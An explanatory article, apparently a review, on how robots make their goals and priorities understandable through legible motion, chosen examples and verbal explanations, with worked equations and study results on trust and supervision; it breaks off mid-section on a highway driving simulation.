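# How robots explain their behaviour to people through motion and words

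## What does it mean for a robot to explain its behaviour?

A robot explains its behaviour when it gives people information that lets them work out why it acts as it does and what it is likely to do next. It can give this information through speech, text, a set of examples or the way it moves. Research on the subject draws on robotics, psychology and human factors (the study of how people work with machines), and researchers have not settled on shared terms. Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues*, reviewed 32 papers and found "transparency", "explainability", "expressivity" and several other words used for much the same thing: a robot's ability to signal its inner workings to a human observer.

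*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical case in which a self-driving car has to change lanes quickly to make a right turn, but another car is in the way. The self-driving car calculates that speeding up to merge in front would be unsafe, so it brakes suddenly and merges behind. Passengers who know that the car drives defensively would expect this, but others may be frightened even though nothing has gone wrong.

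The frightened passenger does not have a sense of how the car trades safety against time. A rough, qualitative grasp of its priorities would be enough, without the equations in its software. Surprise of this sort also makes people want an explanation. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) reports a survey about household robots in which participants who rated a robot's behaviour as more surprising were more likely to want the robot to explain it, though surprise accounted for only part of the variation.

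### Policies, reward functions and mental models

A robot's policy is the rule, programmed or learned, by which it chooses an action in each situation. Its reward function is the score it tries to maximise. Huang and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum,

R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …,

where each φ measures some feature of the situation, such as the distance to other cars or progress towards the destination, and each θ is the weight on that feature. Two cars with identical sensors and engines will drive differently if one puts more weight on distance and the other on progress.

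The passenger's mental model is their working idea of what the car is trying to do, what it can do and what it will do next. Transparency is how well people can understand and predict a robot from what it shows or tells them, so it depends on the person as well as the robot.

Some policies are easy to explain. If an engineer has written a rule that the car must brake whenever the gap in the next lane is shorter than thirty metres, the rule gives the reason for braking. The passenger cannot see the rule but can be told it. Robots that plan with explicit symbols provide more material for an explanation. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, describe systems that store beliefs, goals and intentions separately and log them. When someone asks about an action, a program searches the log for the belief and the goal behind it.

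A neural network has no such items to look up. It turns camera images or other sensor readings into actions through a long series of calculations, using numbers set during training. An engineer can read all of these numbers without finding the reason for an action, which is why people call such networks black boxes. Knowing the reward function helps only partly, because training may have stopped well short of the best possible score. A robot that learned by imitation may have no reward function, because imitation learning goes straight from a person's examples to a policy (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023, *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*). Learned policies also have to produce behaviour in situations that nobody showed them, where a programmed robot would replay a familiar motion with slight changes.

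### Working back from behaviour to reward

People can learn a good deal about a robot's priorities by watching it. Inverse reinforcement learning formalises this by inferring a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward function and learns behaviour that scores well on it.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is going from its dock to the kitchen. The straight route is 4 metres long, including 2 metres of rug, and the route around the rug is 6 metres long. The cleaner loses one point for each metre it travels and another w points for each metre of rug, but the person watching does not know w. The straight route scores −(4 + 2w) and the detour scores −6. The cleaner takes the detour. If it picks the route with the higher score, then 4 + 2w must be greater than 6, so w is greater than 1, which means it is worth travelling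 more than one extra metre to avoid each metre of rug.

The observer can learn only so much from that single detour. In another room, where the straight route is the same but the way round is 9 metres, the cleaner will go round only if w is above 2.5, and the observer cannot yet tell whether it is. The observer can learn nothing about w from the cleaner's route in a room without a rug. The explanations the observer is considering may also all be wrong. Perhaps the cleaner went round because its downward-facing sensor registers dark wool as the edge of a staircase, and not because it was trading off distance against rugs.

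People reason about one another in a similar way. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* gives the example of a colleague who walks three blocks to a cafe even though the office has a free coffee machine. An observer would conclude that the colleague must think highly of the cafe's coffee. This kind of reasoning begins in infancy. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed infants an agent that reached two goals equally often but worked harder to reach one of them. The infants then expected the agent to prefer that goal.

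Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, measured the same kind of reasoning in adults. Participants watched animated figures, introduced as intelligent aliens, move through simple mazes towards one of three marked goals. The animation paused at chosen points, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, a gap in a wall offered a shorter way to goal B. When a figure went round the wall instead of through the gap, participants thought B less likely. When the wall was solid, the same steps lowered B's ratings much less, because there was no shortcut. As with the vacuum cleaner's detour, what people infer from a route depends on which other routes the agent could have taken.

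The researchers compared these ratings with a model that assumes agents mostly take efficient routes and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

A goal is more probable the more plausible it was beforehand and the more likely it makes the observed movements. A version of this model that allowed figures to change goals along the way correlated at 0.97 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.82 for a version with one fixed goal. A much simpler rule, which considered only the latest movement, reached 0.96. In most of the mazes, the results did not separate this rule from the goal-changing model. The two differed where the last few steps were ambiguous but the earlier path was not.

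A place in a maze is simpler to infer than a set of priorities. *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat* (Wise, Charpentier and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to the passenger's problem. In its first experiment, 150 people had to predict the moves of a virtual predator that valued one of three features of its surroundings, such as blue trees or red ground. The surroundings changed from game to game, but the preference stayed the same. Participants predicted the moves well above chance and improved with practice, and nearly all could report the predator's preferences at the end.

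A simpler strategy is to learn what an agent tends to do without inferring its goals. *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* contrasts copying an agent's actions with inferring the rewards behind them, and notes that the inference is more flexible when the agent's preferences differ from the observer's. Wise and colleagues' best-fitting model combined the two strategies, with an average weight of 0.87 on reasoning from a predator's preferences.

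Observers had an easier task in both experiments than they would with most robots. Participants knew which goals or features to consider, and the predator moved without any randomness. A passenger first has to guess what the car's reward function takes into account, and Huang and colleagues expect people's inferences about it to be approximate.

### Who demonstrates to whom

Roboticists have mostly used inverse reinforcement learning to let robots learn from people. A person demonstrates a task, often by guiding the robot's arm by hand, and the robot's software infers what the person was trying to achieve. Huang and colleagues swap the roles, so that the robot acts and the person infers. Explanation here means showing a person examples of the robot's behaviour so that they learn how it acts.

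In practice, each direction creates a need for the other. Habibian and colleagues describe someone teaching a robot arm to assemble a chair. The person shows it how to insert one leg and expects it to insert the rest. But the person does not know whether the arm has learned to insert legs correctly or will break them, so there is a gap between what the robot has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned. The robot can narrow this gap by showing two possible movements that both grasp the leg but carry it to different places. The teacher can then see that the robot has learned how to grasp the leg but not where to place it, and can spend the next lesson on placement.

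### Motion, examples and words

A robot can convey information through its motion while it carries out the task. Researchers distinguish legible motion, which lets an observer quickly infer a goal they do not yet know, from predictable motion, which is what an observer expects when they already know the goal. A car that slowed early and dropped back towards the gap behind the neighbouring car would give its passenger some warning. Motion takes no extra time to read, but it mostly conveys what the robot is doing now.

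Well-chosen examples can show people how a robot generally behaves before they use it. The choice matters because ordinary driving is often uninformative. Huang and colleagues point out that on an empty road, an aggressive car and a defensive one both keep to their lane at the speed limit. A passenger would learn far more from a few well-chosen merges than from an hour on that road.

A robot can use words to explain itself before, during or after a task, and words can give reasons that no movement shows, such as a sensor fault or a rule of the road. However, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) warn in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* that explanations from language models can be long-winded enough to disrupt an interaction, and can be convincing without reflecting the reasoning behind the action.

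### Liking, predicting, trusting and supervising

An explanation can succeed in one respect and fail in another. Studies often measure one outcome but draw conclusions about a different one, so it helps to distinguish four outcomes.

| Outcome | For the passenger in the braking car | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Finds the explanation clear and pleasant | Ratings, or a choice between explanations |
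| Predicting | Can say what the car will do at the next merge | Predictions made before the car acts |
| Trusting | Feels that the car will get them there safely | A questionnaire |
| Supervising | Takes over when the car is about to make a mistake, and otherwise leaves it alone | Interventions in cases where the robot is right and where it is wrong |

People can prefer one kind of explanation even when it doesn't help them predict what a robot will do. *HiBRIDGE* (2026) studied a robot that holds conversations with groups. Participants who saw hierarchical and flat explanations side by side chose the hierarchical kind significantly more often, but neither kind made them better at predicting the robot's behaviour. The prediction task was hard because several behaviours were plausible at once, so this result does not show that the explanations were uninformative.

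The clearest evidence on supervision comes from outside robotics. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) built a simulated AI that judged the fat content of meals from photographs and was right 75 per cent of the time. It explained its answers with either photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. When people had to predict the AI's answer, they preferred and trusted the photographs more. In the realistic task, where they judged the meals themselves with the AI's advice, they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more but noticed the AI's errors better with the photographs. One experiment about food cannot settle how people supervise robots, but it is enough reason not to assume that people supervise a robot well because they rate its explanations highly.

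### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the standard account of trust in machines, is older than most explainable robots. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance, in contrast, is a behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on. Beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. For example, someone may trust a robot but still do the job by hand because setting the robot up takes too long. People who doubt their own skill also rely more on the machine.

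Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and it leads to misuse. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because the crew did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned. Distrust is trust that falls short of what the system can do, and it leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Appropriate trust, also called calibrated trust, matches how reliable the system is.

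Trust in a robot can look right on average and still be useless for judging when to rely on it. Suppose a robot arm places parts correctly 99 times in 100 under good light and 60 times in 100 in the dark, while its operator's confidence falls only from 85 to 80 per cent. Lee and See call this poor resolution, because a large change in ability produces a small change in trust. They also ask for specificity, meaning trust in particular functions at particular moments. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (Sanneman and Shah, 2020) applies this to a vehicle trained mostly on highways, which its owner should trust less on city streets.

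A good explanation will therefore sometimes lower trust. Lee and See's first advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust". Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, defines an "assurance" as any property or behaviour of a system that raises or lowers a user's trust. One of Sanneman and Shah's examples is a factory robot that tells a co-worker it can lift parts of up to 10 kilograms but cannot sense whether anyone is in its workspace. This explanation should make the co-worker more cautious.

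### Ratings and tests of behaviour

Trust is an attitude, so a questionnaire is a reasonable way to measure it, and *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) argues that behaviour is a poor measure of trust. Researchers go wrong when they treat questionnaire answers as evidence of what people will do. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) cites experiments in which reported trust did not match people's actions, and recommends measuring both.

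Ratings are still common. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), participants rated one of three conditions as more useful and complete. They also rated the robot as more dependable in that condition, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.047 before, 0.134 after). These ratings help a designer choose between wordings, but they do not measure whether people could predict the robot's path.

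People's answers to a question about prediction may be ratings rather than predictions. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) asked people whether they had received enough information to predict the outcome of a robot's task, but only after they had watched the attempt and knew the outcome. Wise and colleagues instead collected each prediction before the predator moved.

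A test of whether people rely on a robot appropriately has to include cases where the robot is wrong, and check whether people reject its advice in those cases and follow it in the others. Counting how often people follow the robot is not enough. If a robot gives good advice 80 per cent of the time, a person who always follows it has a perfect compliance score but is wrong every time the robot is.

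The test should also keep people as busy as they would be in real use. Lee and See report that operators whose only job was to monitor an automated system caught almost all of its failures, while operators with other tasks missed more, and experiments with experienced pilots gave the same result.

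## Can a robot reveal its goal by how it moves?

When a robot arm reaches straight for one of two bottles close together, a person watching cannot tell for most of the movement which bottle it will pick up. If the arm first swings out to the side, away from the other bottle, its goal becomes clear sooner. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, showed that predictable and legible motion can conflict in cases like this because they rely on opposite inferences. Motion is predictable when it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible when an observer can quickly infer the goal from the movement.

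In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) use handwriting to illustrate the difference between expected and clear motion. People write a diary in their usual handwriting, as their friends would expect, but write more carefully when someone else has to read the page. The two properties coincide when only one goal could explain the movement. If there is only one bottle on the table, reaching directly for it is both expected and clear.

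### How an observer infers the goal

To plan legible motion, a robot needs a model of the person watching it. Dragan and Srinivasa's model applies Bayes' rule to goals, as Baker and colleagues did for figures in mazes. It assumes that the observer expects the robot to keep some quantity low, such as the length of its path. The observer allows for imperfect paths, but considers a path exponentially less probable as that quantity rises.

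The model then asks how probable the movement so far would be if the robot were heading for a particular goal. That is the share of all paths to the goal, weighted by their probability, that begin with this movement. Adding up every possible path is impractical, so the cheapest path stands in for the rest. The result is

P(G | S→Q) ∝ P(G) × exp(−[C(S→Q) + V(Q→G) − V(S→G)]).

Here S is the start, Q is the robot's current position and G is a possible goal. C(S→Q) is the cost of the robot's path so far, V(Q→G) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to G, and V(S→G) is the lowest possible cost of getting from S to G. P(G) is how probable G seemed before the robot moved. The sum in the square brackets is the extra cost the robot would have incurred by taking this path if G were its goal. The larger that extra cost, the less probable G becomes.

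Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) and might be heading for A at (−1, 4) or B at (1, 4). The observer judges paths by their length and initially thinks the two goals equally likely. The robot heads straight for A and is halfway there, at (−0.5, 2). If its goal is A, it has made no detour. If its goal is B, it has travelled 2.06 and has 2.50 to go, a total of 4.56. The direct route to B is 4.12, so the detour adds 0.44. The observer therefore gives A a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.44), or about 0.61.

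Now suppose the robot swings out to (−1.5, 2) and then turns in towards A. By the turning point, the detour has added 0.44 to the shortest route to A and 1.58 to the shortest route to B, so the observer gives A a probability of about 0.76. The whole path is about 11 per cent longer than the straight one.

The legibility score is a weighted average of the probability that the observer gives the true goal over the course of the movement:

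legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

The weight f(t) is largest at the start, so that early certainty counts most. One choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the total time. The table applies this to the example at four moments, assuming that the robot reaches (−0.5, 2) or (−1.5, 2) at time T/2 and moves steadily before and after.

| Time elapsed | Weight | Probability of A, straight path | Probability of A, exaggerated path |
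|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One quarter | 3 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| One half | 2 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Three quarters | 1 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Weighted average | | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The exaggerated path makes the observer as sure of A after a quarter of the time as the straight path does at halfway.

Dragan and Srinivasa's planner finds a legible path by starting from the most predictable one and repeatedly adjusting it to raise its legibility score. The resulting paths were exaggerated, although nobody programmed the planner to exaggerate. Animators have long exaggerated movements to make them readable.

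### Do people read the motion this way?

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a character reaching towards one of two nearby objects. The character was a simulated dot, the two-armed robot HERB or a person with their head out of shot. Some participants drew the path they expected, watched the video and rated from 1 to 7 how well the movement matched their drawing. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal.

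On average, people rated the direct path 0.8 points closer to what they had expected. On a score that rewarded early correct answers and gave nothing for wrong ones, the legible path averaged 6.75 and the direct path 5.73, while random guessing would have earned about 2.5. Both differences were in the direction the model predicts, but small.

The predictability result also did not hold for HERB, whose direct reach matched people's expectations no better than its curved one. The researchers then asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought its large hand would knock over the other object on a direct approach. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above. Using the model requires knowing what people think the robot is trying to minimize, and people may disagree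 about that when the robot is unfamiliar.

Another difficulty is that the model only compares goals with one another, so it cannot identify a path that makes no sense for any of them. In the worked example, the robot could travel out to (−10, 4) before coming back to A, a path almost five times as long as the straight one. At the far point, the modelled observer's confidence in A would be 0.88, higher than at any moment in the table, but a real observer might well think the robot was broken.

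Dragan and Srinivasa dealt with this by limiting how inefficient the path could be. They tested seven limits with the simulated dot, using answers from 297 people after exclusions. Legibility rose as the limit increased to 40, then levelled off. It did not fall significantly even at 320, but most people there answered either at the very beginning or at the end, which suggested that the middle of the movement confused them. A follow-up with 90 people confirmed this. After watching the first half of the movement, people were more confident and more often right at 40 than at either extreme. At 320, they were significantly more inclined than at 40 to think the robot was heading for neither object.

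### Choosing how much to exaggerate

The best cap depends on the scene and the observer, and the planner also needs the most efficient route to every goal from every point on the path. Finding these routes is easy for a dot on a plane but hard for a many-jointed arm among obstacles. Recent work instead uses diffusion models, which learn movements from examples. Engineers train such a model by adding random noise to recorded movements and having it estimate the noise. To produce a new movement, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by information such as the goal's location.

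In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) made the legibility of a robot's motion adjustable. They generated a wide range of curved paths and labelled each on a scale from −1 for the most ambiguous, through 0 for the predictable path, to 1 for the most legible. The labels depend on how strongly each position along the path favours the true goal over the others, with early positions counting most. One diffusion model generates a path to match the requested label, and a second turns the path into arm movements. In simulated reaching tasks, the paths changed smoothly as the requested label changed. At the highest label, they scored about the same on computed legibility as paths from Legibility Diffuser, a 2024 system that aims only for the clearest movement.

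In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026), the robot chooses for itself whether to move legibly or efficiently. The researchers left a trained diffusion model unchanged and added two small networks to steer it, one trained on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other on the most efficient fifth. Before moving, the robot checks whether another possible goal lies inside an ellipse drawn around its route. If one does, it uses the legible style, and otherwise it takes the efficient path.

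The researchers scored this method on a combination of clarity and efficiency, weighted by how close together the goals were. In ambiguous simulated block-reaching scenes, it scored 0.58, and their reconstruction of Legibility Diffuser scored 0.61. In unambiguous scenes, the method scored 0.74 and the reconstruction 0.43, because the method did not exaggerate unnecessarily. It also ran on a physical arm, where computing a movement took about five seconds.

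Neither study had people watch the robot. Both measured clarity partly by how far the path stayed from the wrong object. That distance keeps increasing as the robot swings wider, well past the point where Dragan and Srinivasa's participants became confused. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues' robot is unlikely to exaggerate more than its training examples did, which somewhat reduces the risk of confusing people if those examples look sensible to them.

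### Clutter, viewpoint and several observers

A table with only two objects on it is close to the ideal case for revealing a goal through motion. When possible goals are closer together, the robot has to exaggerate more to distinguish them. With three goals in a row, the most legible route to the middle one is the direct route, because a swing to either side would suggest a neighbouring goal. Obstacles are also a problem, because Dragan and Srinivasa's planner will pass closer to an obstacle than people expect if that makes the goal clearer.

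In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) tested how well 40 people could guess which object a real Baxter robot was reaching for. The table held either five objects in a row or 20 bunched together. The robot paused partway through each reach while participants ranked their guesses. The researchers compared an established legible planner with their own, which moves the robot's hand as if the target attracted it and every other object repelled it. The two planners did about equally well with five objects. With 20, the new planner did significantly better, but people's guesses were much further from the target under both. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since a table with 20 objects offers more wrong answers.

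Participants said sharp turns confused them, and many asked for smoother or straighter movements. They also disliked the sudden stops, although these may have come more from the pauses in the experiment than from the planners.

A path that is clear from one chair may be ambiguous or out of sight from another. *Legibot* (Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani, 2024) presents a planner for a robot waiter that estimates where the customer is facing and works out the path the customer would expect for each possible table. It then looks for a path whose direction of travel resembles the expected one for the right table and differs from the others. The planner ignores any stretch outside the customer's 120-degree field of view and adds a penalty for leaving that field. It also drops the rule that early movements matter most, because the customer may not have been looking when the robot set off.

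Amirian and colleagues cite restaurant research in which tailoring a robot's path to one customer helped that customer identify its goal but could make the goal harder for other observers to identify. The robot could instead take the path that works best for the group, though that path may not be the clearest for any particular member.

### Showing what the robot cannot do

A robot that cannot finish a task may stop before anyone can tell what it was trying to do. If it has grasped a cup that is too heavy to lift, it can no longer reveal its goal by the path its hand takes. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, had the robot make a visible attempt instead. The hand stays still while the rest of the body moves as the hand would have moved. The robot raises its elbow when it cannot lift the cup, and leans its whole body forwards when it cannot move a shelf.

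The planner compares the movement of the elbow, shoulder and base with the movement the hand should have made. If v₁ is the movement of one of these points, v₂ is the hand's intended movement and θ is the angle between them, the planner tries to make

‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖ (cos θ)^k

as large as possible. Big movements in the right direction score highest, and a larger k puts more emphasis on direction. Two more obvious approaches worked badly. When the robot copied the joint angles of a successful lift, its elbow went down. When each body part copied its own movement from a successful push, the robot swung to the left.

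After two smaller studies of timing and repetition, the researchers settled on a fast attempt and a slower return, performed three times. They showed 120 people videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks. Half saw these attempts. The other half saw the robot repeatedly approach the point of failure and back away, with the same timing and number of repeats. Of those who saw the attempts, 95 per cent picked the correct goal from four options, compared with 60 per cent of the other group. The gain was largest for the two pushing tasks, where a hand resting on a shelf could be doing several things, whereas a robot reaching for a cup is probably going to lift it.

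People also became better at identifying why the robot had failed, though less decisively. Their average ranking of the correct cause among five options improved from 3.02 to 1.98. Another option was that the robot was not strong enough, and the motion looks the same whether the cup is too heavy or the arm is too weak. The motion does help people rule out a flat battery or a software crash. When participants compared the two kinds of motion, they also rated the robot that made the attempts as more trustworthy and were more willing to help it. The method covers only tasks in which the hand gets stuck on the way to a known position, so a robot could not use it to show that it had failed to recognise the cup.

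### Showing a person what the robot thinks they want

In most of these experiments, people only watched. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) also tested predictable and legible motion in a physical task that people and a robot did together, and found gains in performance and in ratings of trust and comfort.

Shared control is a closer kind of collaboration. A person with a motor impairment steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot guesses what they are reaching for and helps. The person chooses the goal but cannot see the robot's guess. If the arm takes the shortest route towards a tissue and a cup stands in nearly the same direction, the user cannot tell which object the robot has guessed, so they do not know whether to let go of the joystick.

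The robot also has to respond several times a second to someone whose next move it cannot foresee, so it has no complete path to score. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, therefore score each small movement a:

L(a) = log P(a | inferred goal) − log P(a | most easily confused alternative).

Each probability is how likely a person aiming for that goal would be to make that movement. A movement that fits both goals equally well scores zero, and one that is three times as likely for the tissue as for the cup scores about 1.1. The robot picks the movement that best combines this score with progress towards the goal. It takes more control when it is confident and close to the goal, and full control if the user lets go.

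Liu and colleagues first tested the system in a simulation with 20 people and two targets close together. Each trial paused halfway so that participants could say whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred. They named the inferred target correctly in 54 per cent of trials with ordinary assistance, barely better than chance, compared with 96 per cent with medium legibility and 99 per cent with high legibility. People found the high setting more intuitive but rated collaboration no better than at the medium setting, and some thought the robot was too assertive.

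Fifteen people then used a physical arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 centimetres apart, making five attempts with ordinary assistance and five with legible assistance. With legible assistance, user effort, measured as the average size of the joystick input, was 27 per cent lower, but the average time for the task rose from 9.91 to 11.13 seconds. Because the legible trials lasted longer, total input fell by only roughly 18 per cent on these averages. For someone who finds a joystick tiring, the reduced effort may be worth an extra second or so.

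The researchers did not test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong. Legible motion might help a user notice and correct the mistake, but the robot would also push harder towards the wrong object.

### Passing someone in a hallway

A person walking towards a robot in a corridor can usually see where it is going, but needs to know which side it will pass on. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, compared these two kinds of information. They had 45 people walk back and forth along a 2-metre-wide hallway, placing stickers at each end, while a wheeled robot travelled the other way.

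Every participant met the robot under five controllers. One made the robot's destination legible, and one had no legibility term. A third signalled a passing side chosen at random. The other two adapted the side they signalled to the way the person was walking. One of these, Social Momentum, treats the robot and the person as a pair turning around each other. The direction of the turn gives the passing side, and its strength shows how clear that side has become.

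Signalling the destination helped least. It keeps the robot on the direct line down the corridor, which is the predictable path anyway, and one participant complained that the robot "took the same path I was moving". People sped up and slowed down less under all three controllers that signalled a side. They rated the two adaptive ones most competent, at 5.75 and 5.66 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.62 for the destination controller.

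Goyal and colleagues also measured how long before their closest approach the person and robot were on course to pass at least 0.8 metres apart. This time was 0.08 seconds when the robot signalled its destination and between 1.16 and 1.63 seconds when it signalled a side. An early swerve by the robot would lengthen this time even if the person inferred nothing from it, so the measure does not isolate what people understood. Participants did not report any difference in how quickly they could tell where the robot wanted to go, but this question may have been a poor test because the destination was never in doubt.

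The benefit did not depend on the robot choosing the customary side. Most encounters ended with the pair passing on the same side, which suggests a convention. The random controller broke this convention most often, but people still settled on a course earlier with it than with the destination controller or the one without legibility.

Pedestrians often look at their phones and may miss a subtle signal. In a second study, Goyal and colleagues had another 45 people do the same task while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. They compared the two adaptive controllers with the one that had no legibility term. The distracted participants walked more slowly than those in the first study, but they still walked more smoothly with Social Momentum than with the controller that had no legibility term, and both adaptive controllers again put the pair on a clear course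 earlier. Participants' ratings of the robot did not differ significantly between controllers, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the effect.

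## Which examples of its behaviour show what a robot is trying to achieve?

A clear reach can show which bottle a robot is trying to get, but a single movement rarely shows how a self-driving car weighs safety against time. A passenger can see that trade-off only when the two conflict, which may not happen for hours. Huang and colleagues therefore propose a training phase before the first ride. A program searches for the situations in which the car's normal driving reveals most about its reward function, and shows the passenger what the car does in them.

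Even in a very simple world, some situations reveal more about a robot's goal than others. *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (Huang, 2019) describes a robot on a grid that earns 10 points for reaching a dark blue square and 1 point for a light blue one, and loses 10 points for entering a grey square. If the robot starts next to the dark blue square, it steps straight onto it, and an observer cannot tell whether it avoids grey squares. If it starts next to the light blue square, it passes up the easy point and goes all the way round the grey squares to the dark blue one. This trip shows that it strongly prefers dark blue and avoids grey.

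### Choosing situations for a modelled observer

Let θ be any set of weights that the car might put on the features in its reward function, and θ* the set it really has. In each situation, the car takes the path ξ that scores highest under θ*. The program treats the passenger as someone who starts with a belief P(θ) about the weights and updates it by Bayes' rule after each example:

P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(ξ₁ | θ) × … × P(ξₙ | θ).

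P(ξ | θ) is how likely the passenger thinks the car would be to take path ξ if it had weights θ. The program searches for the situations that maximize P(θ* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ), the probability the passenger assigns to the true weights θ* after seeing paths ξ₁, …, ξₙ.

Suppose a passenger is considering only two possibilities, an aggressive car and a defensive one, and thinks them equally likely. The car is in fact aggressive. An empty road, where both cars drive alike, leaves the passenger's belief that the car is aggressive at 0.5. At a contested merge, an aggressive car would speed up and cut in, while a defensive one would brake. The passenger sees the car cut in. If the relative likelihood of that path is 1 for an aggressive car and e^−2 (about 0.14) for a defensive one, the belief that the car is aggressive rises to

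0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × e^−2) ≈ 0.88.

A second merge of the same kind would raise it to 0.98. The program would show the merge and leave out the empty road.

The program has thousands of situations to choose from and cannot compare every possible set, so it picks them one at a time. It first picks the situation that raises the belief most, then the one that raises it most from there, and so on. It stops after ten examples, or earlier if no further example helps.

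### Exact and approximate observers

The program's choices depend on how it defines P(ξ | θ). Earlier researchers, who used examples to teach reward functions to other machines, assumed exact inference. An exact observer rules out every candidate set of weights under which the path is not the best possible one. In Huang and colleagues' driving simulation, this observer needs only one example, because the program can find a situation in which every wrong candidate would have produced a slightly different path, and the exact observer notices any difference, however small.

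People cannot infer a robot's weights exactly, because they see its path only roughly and cannot work out the best path for every set of weights. Huang and colleagues therefore modelled several approximate observers. Some eliminate a candidate set of weights only if its best path is more than a fixed distance from the path they saw. Others never eliminate a candidate completely, but multiply its probability by e^(−λd), where d is the distance between the two paths and λ controls how sharply the probability falls as d grows.

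The researchers measured distance in three ways. Distance by reward is how many fewer points the observed path scores than the candidate's best path, using the candidate's weights. It suits a passenger who cannot tell apart two paths with nearly equal scores, even if they look different. Distance by physical path is the average gap between the car's positions on the two paths, and suits a passenger who confuses paths that look alike. Distance by type of manoeuvre is zero if both paths use the same manoeuvre and infinite otherwise, so merging just behind another car counts the same as merging well behind it. Each distance can be used with elimination or reweighting, but the two give the same result when every distance is zero or infinite, so there are five different approximate observers.

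Gradual reweighting by reward leads to the same formula as maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method robots use to learn from people. The formula allows for a person's imperfect observation of the robot, while in inverse reinforcement learning it allows for imperfect demonstrations.

For the same two candidates, the table shows how strongly each observer believes the car is aggressive after seeing one example. Both approximate observers measure distance by physical path. One eliminates candidates more than 1 metre away, and the other reweights candidates with λ = 1 per metre. Each candidate is assumed to have a single best path in each situation.

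| Situation | Average gap between aggressive and defensive paths | Exact observer | Eliminating observer | Reweighting observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 0 m | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Another car some way ahead | 0.5 m | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Contested merge | 2 m | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

A program that assumes either approximate observer will choose the merge over the example with the car some way ahead, but one that assumes an exact observer has no basis for preferring the merge.

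Picking examples one at a time comes close to the best possible set if the observer starts out thinking all candidate goals are equally likely and then eliminates them. An example rules out the same goals whenever it appears, so showing it later never rules out more than showing it earlier.

The researchers set the elimination distance and λ by trying values from 0.00001 to 100,000, not by measuring them in people. For each, they kept the value that made the program select the largest number of distinct examples, provided that the examples after the first raised the observer's belief by at least 0.1. They reasoned that people can learn from examples but need more than one or two.

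### Testing the examples on people

The simulated car drove in the middle lane of a three-lane highway with one other car nearby. Its goal was to merge right or carry on forwards. Huang and colleagues created 21,216 situations by varying the goal and the other car's position and speed. In two thirds of them (14,144), the car could reach its goal without having to deal with the other car. Each remaining situation allowed two manoeuvres. When merging, the car could go in front of the other car or behind it. With a car ahead, it could follow or pass. With a tailgater behind, it could speed up to get away or change lanes.

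The reward had five features: closeness to the other car, acceleration, change from the initial speed, turning and distance from the goal. With the true weights, the car was not overly cautious about other cars. The program considered 1,000 candidate sets of weights.

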